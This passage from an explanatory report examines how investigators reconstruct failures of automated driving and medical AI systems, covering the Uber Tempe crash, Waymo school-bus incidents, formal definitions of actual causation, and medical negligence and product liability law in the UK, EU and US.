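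| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's classification and previous positions to predict its path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions. For more than four seconds, it therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects that were standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

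Another rule took effect 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking, without alerting the operator, because the company worried about false alarms. After the wait, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

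The software followed its design and reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a search for error messages would have found nothing.

Video from inside the car showed that the operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The video of the road could have misled investigators, because the woman who was hit becomes visible on it only about two seconds before impact. When they visited the road at the same time of night, visibility was much better than in the video, and the operator would have had a clear line of sight from at least 5.6 seconds before impact. A stored scan can instead make a bleed seem easier to spot than it was, because a bleed that is obvious at full resolution may have been hard to see on the screen the doctor used.

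### Changing one thing and running it again

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly.

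Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. But by then Uber had changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and no longer waited before braking. The simulation therefore does not show which change would have saved her. Both companies also had an interest in the results.

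The logs allow rough estimates of what individual changes would have done. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second.

| Change | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 39 mph (logged) |
| No one-second wait | Impact at 30 to 35 mph |
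| No wait, and full braking at once | Impact at about 18 mph |
| Braking starts 2.6 seconds before impact, with the old limits | Car stops about 8 metres short |

These estimates come from the logged speeds and are not NTSB findings. They suggest that removing the wait would not have been enough and that the software needed to predict her path earlier.

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Correcting any one of several failures might therefore have saved the woman's life, so each of them passes the but-for test. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. No rerun can justify that ranking, because the ranking depends on a judgement about what to emphasise. One could reasonably put Uber first, since it had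 cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier.

### What an explanation would have added

A heatmap or a set of feature scores might have shown developers why the software classified the woman as a bicycle, perhaps because the laser reflections from her bicycle outweighed those from her body. But it would not have shown that the software discarded her previous positions or waited a second before braking, because ordinary programming rules did this after the classification. Investigators found these rules by comparing the logs with the design.

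An explanation computed after a crash requires the stored inputs and the exact model version, so it cannot replace them. It is most useful for suggesting what to change in a rerun, especially when one large neural network does most of the processing and has no readable rules to inspect. If a heatmap highlights a bicycle, the investigator can remove the bicycle from the sensor data and see whether the classification changes.

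### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless cars, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo said it had updated every car by 17 November.

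Most of the incidents under investigation happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Either the update did not fully remove the fault, or something else can produce the same behaviour. The causal explanation seemed thorough, with a mechanism, a software version and dates that fitted, but it may be wrong about later incidents even if it is right about the first ones.

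NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents, in which a remote worker played a part. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

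School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstated the evidence, because the NTSB had published only preliminary facts and had not determined a cause. The worker's answer was wrong, but investigators still need to know what the worker could see, why the software needed a worker's answer, and whether the car would have stayed stopped if the answer had been "Yes". A rerun could settle the last question. Philip Koopman, who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

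### Who holds the records

Logs can show that a witness's account is incomplete. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that he had switched on the self-driving software (Fortune, 2026). He had, but data from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

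However, the manufacturer often controls the logs. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the public cannot check them. Independent recordings help investigators. After a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, they could use footage from a school security camera as well as from the car (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

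A hospital that buys AI software is in a similar position. Its contract should give it the logs and require the maker to keep old model versions and rerun disputed cases for an outside expert.

### Explanations for pilots, certifiers and investigators

Aviation regulators want companies to plan for investigations before a system enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in a Concept Paper on AI. It published the latest version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 as a draft for a ten-week consultation (EASA, 2026). The draft extends Issue 2, from March 2024, to more techniques and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention (EASA).

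Issue 2 distinguishes explanations by who needs them. It treats explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators as part of EASA's requirements for AI assurance, and explanations for pilots and other users as a matter of human factors:

- **Pilots** need explanations that are clear, relevant to the task, and available at the right moment and level of detail. In an emergency, that may mean very little detail.
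- **Certifiers** need the company to identify who requires which explanations, and to document the methods that provide them.
- **Investigators** need the system to record the data that would explain its behaviour and its interaction with the crew after a flight, and they need a way to retrieve the data.

This division makes sense because a pilot may have seconds to use an explanation, while an investigator has months. It also makes recorded data part of explainability, and hospital buyers could benefit from doing the same. EASA adds in its conference paper that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The Concept Paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

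### Explanations in a safety case

Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli (2022) examined where explanations fit into a safety case, using the example of a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanation methods can provide useful evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves.

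For instance, feature scores confirmed by reruns could support the claim that a model relies on clinically relevant variables, but not that patients do better when doctors follow the model.

A safety case also helps after an accident, because investigators can look for the claim that turned out to be false. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan. A safety case would have included the claim that the operator would take over in an emergency, and the company already had evidence against this claim. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Operators also told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which the software was not designed to handle.

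In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia and colleagues argued that explanations of a model must be accompanied by explanations of the human decisions made while developing it. In the Tempe case, for example, the one-second wait makes sense only to someone who knows that Uber was trying to avoid false alarms, and people can ask Uber whether that was a good enough reason.

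### Investigations in hospitals

Hospitals traditionally used root cause analysis, in which a team starts from the harm and asks why each step happened. This can lead the team to stop at one cause, often a member of staff. The English health service now encourages investigators to look at how people, tasks, technology and the organisation affected one another. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients without assigning blame.

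Hospital investigators have published much less about AI than road investigators have. Taylor (2026) reports in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* that HSSIB recently began investigating ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy that doesn't appear in the final note. If the hospital kept only that note, nobody can tell whether the software left the allergy out or the doctor deleted it. The hospital needs to keep the software's first draft and the doctor's edits, and the audio if privacy rules allow.

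Incident reports cover more cases, but in less detail. In *More than algorithms*, David Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events reported to the FDA that involved medical devices with machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely as the rest to involve harm. Many such reports are voluntary, and they are often incomplete, so the percentages may not reflect how common each problem is. They still suggest that a log of the model's outputs alone would miss much of what goes wrong.

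### When either failure was enough

Even with complete records, it may be unclear what counts as a cause. Suppose a hospital uses software that reads head scans and pages the stroke team when it finds a bleed. One night the software misses a bleed while the paging system is down, and treatment starts two hours late. In this case of overdetermination, neither failure passes the but-for test, because the other alone would have caused the delay.

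Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that deals with such cases. (The image tool ReX is based on the same work.) The definition applies to a structural causal model, and has three steps:

1. Check that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Look for a setting of the other variables in which the outcome depends on the suspected cause, so that the outcome occurs with it and not without it.
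3. Check that the suspected cause contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the first two steps.

We can test whether each failure was a cause by supposing that the other had not happened. If the paging system had been working, treatment would have been delayed only if the software missed the bleed, so the miss is a cause. If the software had found the bleed, treatment would have been delayed only if the paging system was down, so the outage is a cause too.

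The second step needs limits, because almost anything could make a difference with enough imagined changes. Three versions of the definition set different limits. In the 2001 version, the investigator may change other variables as long as the suspected cause still produces the outcome. The 2005 version also requires the suspected cause to produce the outcome when the investigator makes only some of those changes. In Halpern's 2015 version, the investigator may hold other variables only at the values they actually had.

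Under the 2015 version, the miss is not a cause by itself. The paging system can only stay down or be left alone, and in either case correcting only the miss would still leave treatment late. Correcting both failures would prevent the delay, so the pair is the cause and each failure is part of it.

The 2001 and 2005 versions give different results if the software misses the bleed, but the radiologist ignores the software, sees the bleed herself and cannot reach the team because paging is down. The software's miss has no effect, yet the 2001 version counts it as a cause because the investigator may imagine both that paging worked and that the radiologist relied on the software. Under the 2005 version, the investigator must also imagine that paging worked but the radiologist still ignored the software. In that case the miss does not delay treatment, so the 2005 version does not count it as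 a cause.

The result can also depend on how the investigator builds the causal model. On the night when both systems failed, the software never sent a page, so there was no page for the paging system to lose. Suppose the investigator adds a variable for "a page was sent and lost", which was actually "no". If that variable is held at "no" and the reading is corrected, treatment happens on time. The miss is now a cause by itself, and the outage is no longer a cause in any version.

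| Case | 2001 version | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems fail | Miss and outage are each a cause | Miss and outage are each a cause | The pair is the cause |
| Radiologist sees the bleed; paging is down | Miss and outage are each a cause | Outage only | Outage only |
| Both systems fail; model includes lost pages | Miss only | Miss only | Miss only |

Both models of the first night fit the same facts. The more detailed one seems better for deciding what delayed this patient, because it reflects the order of events. The choice of model hardly matters for preventing the next delay, since the hospital has to fix both systems. An investigator who uses the definition should publish the model and justify the choice of variables.

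### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) added a measure of how much each cause mattered, in *Responsibility and Blame*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this cause. For the software's miss, k is 1, because the outcome would depend on the miss if paging had worked. The miss therefore has a degree of responsibility of one half, and so does the outage. If a third failure had also been enough to delay treatment, each of the three would have a degree of one third. In the model that includes lost pages, the miss has a degree of 1 and the outage has a degree of 0.

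These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. If a vigilant operator or an earlier prediction of the woman's path would each have prevented the Tempe crash, both failures have a degree of 1. The measure also doesn't account for what anyone knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected, given what they knew before acting. A hospital that left its paging system unrepaired after weekly failures would deserve more blame than one whose system had worked for ten years, even though the outage has a degree of one half in both cases.

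## Proving causation and assigning responsibility in law

Courts do not calculate degrees of responsibility in this way. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. If she sues the software's maker under product liability law, she must show that a defect, rather than a breach of duty, caused the damage, so in Europe she can win without proving anyone was careless.

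In an invented case, a woman comes to an emergency department with a severe headache that began within seconds, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The hospital's software estimates her risk of a bleed at 2%, lists normal blood pressure and alertness as the main reasons, and recommends sending her home without a scan. The doctor follows the recommendation. That night a second, larger bleed leaves the woman with brain damage.

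| Element | What an explanation could help prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Nothing | That the defendant owed her a duty |
| Breach by the doctor | What the doctor saw on the screen | What a competent doctor would have done |
| Defect in the software | That the software ignored a sign of danger, if reruns confirm it | How often the software misses bleeds |
| Causation | What the software would have recommended without the defect | What the doctor would then have done, and whether earlier treatment would have helped |
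| Damage | Nothing | How badly the bleed injured her |

### Breach and defect

The doctor and the hospital clearly owe the woman a duty of care. An English hospital cannot pass its duty on to a supplier, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary on new guidance about how existing law applies to AI.

English courts use the Bolam test to decide whether the doctor breached her duty. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that the test is whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way. Experts would probably testify that no responsible doctor sends home a patient with a sudden severe headache because of a 2% score.

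The stored explanation could help either side. The doctor can point to two sensible reasons on her screen. The woman's lawyers can reply that the doctor should have been suspicious because the list left out the sudden onset. A court should be careful with that reply, because clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues remained much less accurate with a biased model even when heatmaps showed signs of the bias.

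Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, says in a passage quoted by the patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk that doctors who reject a correct AI output may face allegations of negligence, while those who follow a wrong one may become a "liability sink", the obvious target for damages. The Bolam test offers some protection because it depends on what responsible colleagues would have done with the same information, not on whether the software was right. But doctors have had little time to develop an accepted practice for relying on AI.

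A wrong output doesn't prove that the software is defective either. If the maker had truthfully stated that it misses 5% of bleeds, this patient could be one of the 5%. Suppose her expert reruns the software on the stored record with the onset changed from "within seconds" to "over several hours", and the output is still 2%. Suppose also that the same change makes no difference in 200 other records. That would be strong evidence of a defect in software meant to assess headaches. The list of main reasons on the doctor's screen could not have provided this evidence, because it doesn't show what the software ignored.

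### Causation and damage

Against the maker, the woman has to establish three links:

| Link | Evidence | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defect, the software would have recommended a scan | A rerun with the defect corrected | The risk rises to 31%, enough for a scan |
| The doctor would have ordered it | Her testimony, and logs of what she did after similar recommendations | 80% likely |
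| An earlier scan would have prevented the brain damage | Studies of early treatment, and a neurosurgeon's opinion | 60% likely |

Tests on the model can establish only the first link. If the other two probabilities are independent, the chance that a sound recommendation would have prevented her brain damage is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, just below the usual legal threshold. She might still win, because courts often decide disputed facts one at a time and treat each as settled once it is more likely than not. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether this is a mistake.

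The woman needs to prove only the last causal link in her claim against the doctor. If every competent doctor would have ordered a scan, she would have had one but for the breach, whatever the software recommended. The doctor can't avoid liability by testifying that she would have sent the woman home anyway. In *Bolitho* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing problems. The House of Lords accepted that a patient can prove causation by showing that any competent doctor would have given the treatment the defendant says she would have withheld. The child's family lost because an expert reasonably supported withholding it.

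A patient may therefore find it easier to prove causation against the doctor than against the software's maker, even when the software was the main problem. This is one way clinicians could become a liability sink.

A negligence claim can fail for lack of causation even when the breach of duty is obvious. In *Barnett* (1969), a hospital doctor refused to see a man who had unknowingly drunk tea containing arsenic. The man died, but his widow lost her claim because treatment would have come too late to save him.

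If early treatment had only a 40% chance of preventing the brain damage, the outcome of her claim could depend on where she sues. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a man for a lost chance of survival after a delayed cancer diagnosis had reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. In *Herskovits* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington State allowed a claim over a similar delay that had reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. An explanation of the model provides no evidence of what a patient's chances were with or without the delay.

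### The EU's new product liability rules

Proving a defect requires access to the software, which the maker usually controls. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this problem for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Each member state must implement the directive in its own law by that date, so a patient's lawyer also needs to check the national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

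The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess defectiveness, they must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release.

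Once a patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume:

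- a defect, if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage;
- the causal link, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect;
- the defect, the causal link or both, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely.

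The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the directive's preamble, a patient who claims excessive difficulty does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove.

In the headache case, the woman could ask for the exact model version, the test results and the logs. If the maker wrongly withheld them, the court would presume a defect. If reruns proved that the software ignored sudden onset, the court could presume the causal link, because brain damage is typical of a missed bleed. She might then not have to prove what the doctor would have done, though courts have not yet decided this. The maker could try to rebut the presumption with logs showing that this doctor never followed recommendations to scan. The doctor's negligence would not reduce what the maker owes the patient.

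Evidence from other patients could also help her. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice held that if pacemakers of a particular series have a potential defect, a court can treat each of them as defective without examining the individual device. The argument should be even stronger for software, since every copy of a version is identical.

The effect of the presumption for complex cases will vary by country. Irish courts already require only that a civil claim be more likely true than not, so a presumption that depends on showing a "likely" defect may change little there. German judges normally have to be fully convinced, so the presumption could decide a case in Germany.

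The directive also makes opacity less protective for makers. A patient can cite the system's complexity to argue for a presumption, and the maker then needs evidence about its own system to rebut it. In addition to their duties to inform hospitals under the AI Act, makers therefore have a financial reason to keep old versions and build systems that experts can test.

None of this helps a patient who sues only the doctor or the hospital for negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, or the system's failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore remain under national rules, some of which already help patients. German law, for example,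 presumes causation after a gross treatment error.

### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

American malpractice claims have the same basic elements as English ones, and expert witnesses usually describe what a competent doctor would have done. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, finds that there is little case law on AI-related injuries. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello expects courts to cope, but slowly and with inconsistent early rulings. One of her co-authors adds that defendants may blame each other, and that their contracts may already have shifted liability between them.

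The woman could also sue the maker. American procedure gives claimants broad access to a defendant's documents, so disclosure is less of a problem than it has been in much of Europe. But no general federal rule makes software a product under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The ruling came too early in the case to establish a defect, and it concerned a companion chatbot, so it did not decide how courts should treat medical software.

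Which state claims a patient can bring also depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims about devices that received the FDA's full premarket approval. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices use, generally lack this protection under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Makers of software that is exempt from FDA review because clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations have no premarket approval to rely on either.

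In most states, a device maker can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. An explanation could therefore shift responsibility from the maker to the doctor. For example, if a device displayed "This score does not consider how suddenly the headache began", the maker could argue that it had warned the doctor, although the patient could still challenge the design. A specific warning like this is useful to a doctor who has time to read it, but a long list of limitations in a manual might protect the maker without helping the doctor or the patient.

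### Who should answer for the error

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals responded to the FDA's discussion paper by asking the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA can impose duties on these companies, but state law largely determines who pays an injured patient.

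Later in October, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a scheme that divides responsibility more. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause can require a hospital to pay for claims against the software company, whoever made the mistake.

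Others put more weight on the clinician's final judgement. The FDA's exemption for some software depends on clinicians not relying primarily on the software's recommendations. In Britain, Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* reports official guidance that family practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI that drafts notes. This view has some merit, because a doctor can question and examine the patient, and the risk of liability gives her a reason to do so.

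However, liability can prevent only errors that the person facing it could have avoided. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a "human in the loop" can end up only nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. The doctor in the headache case knew about the sudden onset, so it is fair to hold her responsible for ignoring it. If the software had instead dropped a line from a laboratory report before she could see it, the maker or the hospital should be held responsible.

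For hospital doctors in England's National Health Service (NHS), the fear of becoming a liability sink is mainly about consequences other than paying damages. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the service, advises that its indemnity still applies if staff use AI in unapproved ways while treating NHS patients as part of their job. The indemnity does not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. Doctors may also worry about professional discipline and their reputation.

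Making developers solely responsible could leave patients worse off. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, fears that injured people will have to bring costly claims against foreign software companies. It would be better for the patient to claim from the hospital and for the hospital to recover the money from the developer, which has the means and incentive to fix the defect. Indemnification clauses that favour vendors would undermine this arrangement.

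### The UK National Commission

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare considered this dispute in its report, published on 10 September 2026. The Commission's remit included how to distribute liability for harm, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs write that people mostly debated how, rather than whether, healthcare should use AI, and wanted accountability to remain clear.

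HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the main proposals, which would give manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff do not bear full responsibility after installation. The health department would bring organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

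The Commission also recommends more transparency about where AI is used in patients' care, better information for device users, more regular performance reports, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Performance reports could be especially valuable in court. A report that the headache software had missed a third of sudden-onset bleeds at other hospitals would support a claim of defect, and could also show that the maker knew of the problem.

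The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). In Taylor's post for HSSIB, the English safety investigator, HSSIB's interim chief executive welcomed the idea that no single organisation is responsible for AI safety. That principle is good for preventing accidents, but injured patients need to know whom to claim from, and a contract between a hospital and a manufacturer may not make this clear.

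Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's warning about liability sinks and its view that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. But it was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in protecting doctors, but there is a real gap in the law. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports Medical Protection's view that British law does not clearly define AI systems as products. Medical Protection's press release notes that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing product liability law, including how it applies to digital products. Until the law changes, a British patient could find it harder to bring a claim against a software maker than a patient in the EU would.

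### Four documented failures

More transparency would not have prevented every known failure of medical AI. In most of the four documented cases that *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines, the main failure was a lack of validation or monitoring, not a missing explanation. The paper uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where laws exist but nobody has clearly assigned responsibilities or put them into practice.

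IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments and displayed supporting evidence from medical literature. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal documents that described unsafe recommendations and said the system had been trained on hypothetical patients. In one case, it recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding for an invented patient who was already bleeding severely. The displayed literature gave doctors a form of explanation, but they needed evidence that real patients would do well on the recommended treatments.

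The Epic Sepsis Model was in use at hundreds of American hospitals when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis despite triggering alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Local validation before installation would have revealed this poor performance. An explanation could have shown that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because doctors had already begun to treat a suspected infection.

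Google researchers studied the use of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs at clinics in Thailand. The software had been very accurate in earlier tests, but in its first six months at the clinics it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many nurses worked in badly lit rooms, and slow internet connections caused further delays. A clearer reason for each rejection might have helped a nurse retake a photograph, but only testing in the clinics could have shown how often the software would fail there.

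Better disclosure would have helped most with an American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Feature scores could have faithfully explained each cost prediction without revealing the harm. If hospitals had been told plainly that the score predicts cost, they would have had a reason to check it against patients' actual health. The researchers found the bias by doing that check separately for Black and white patients.
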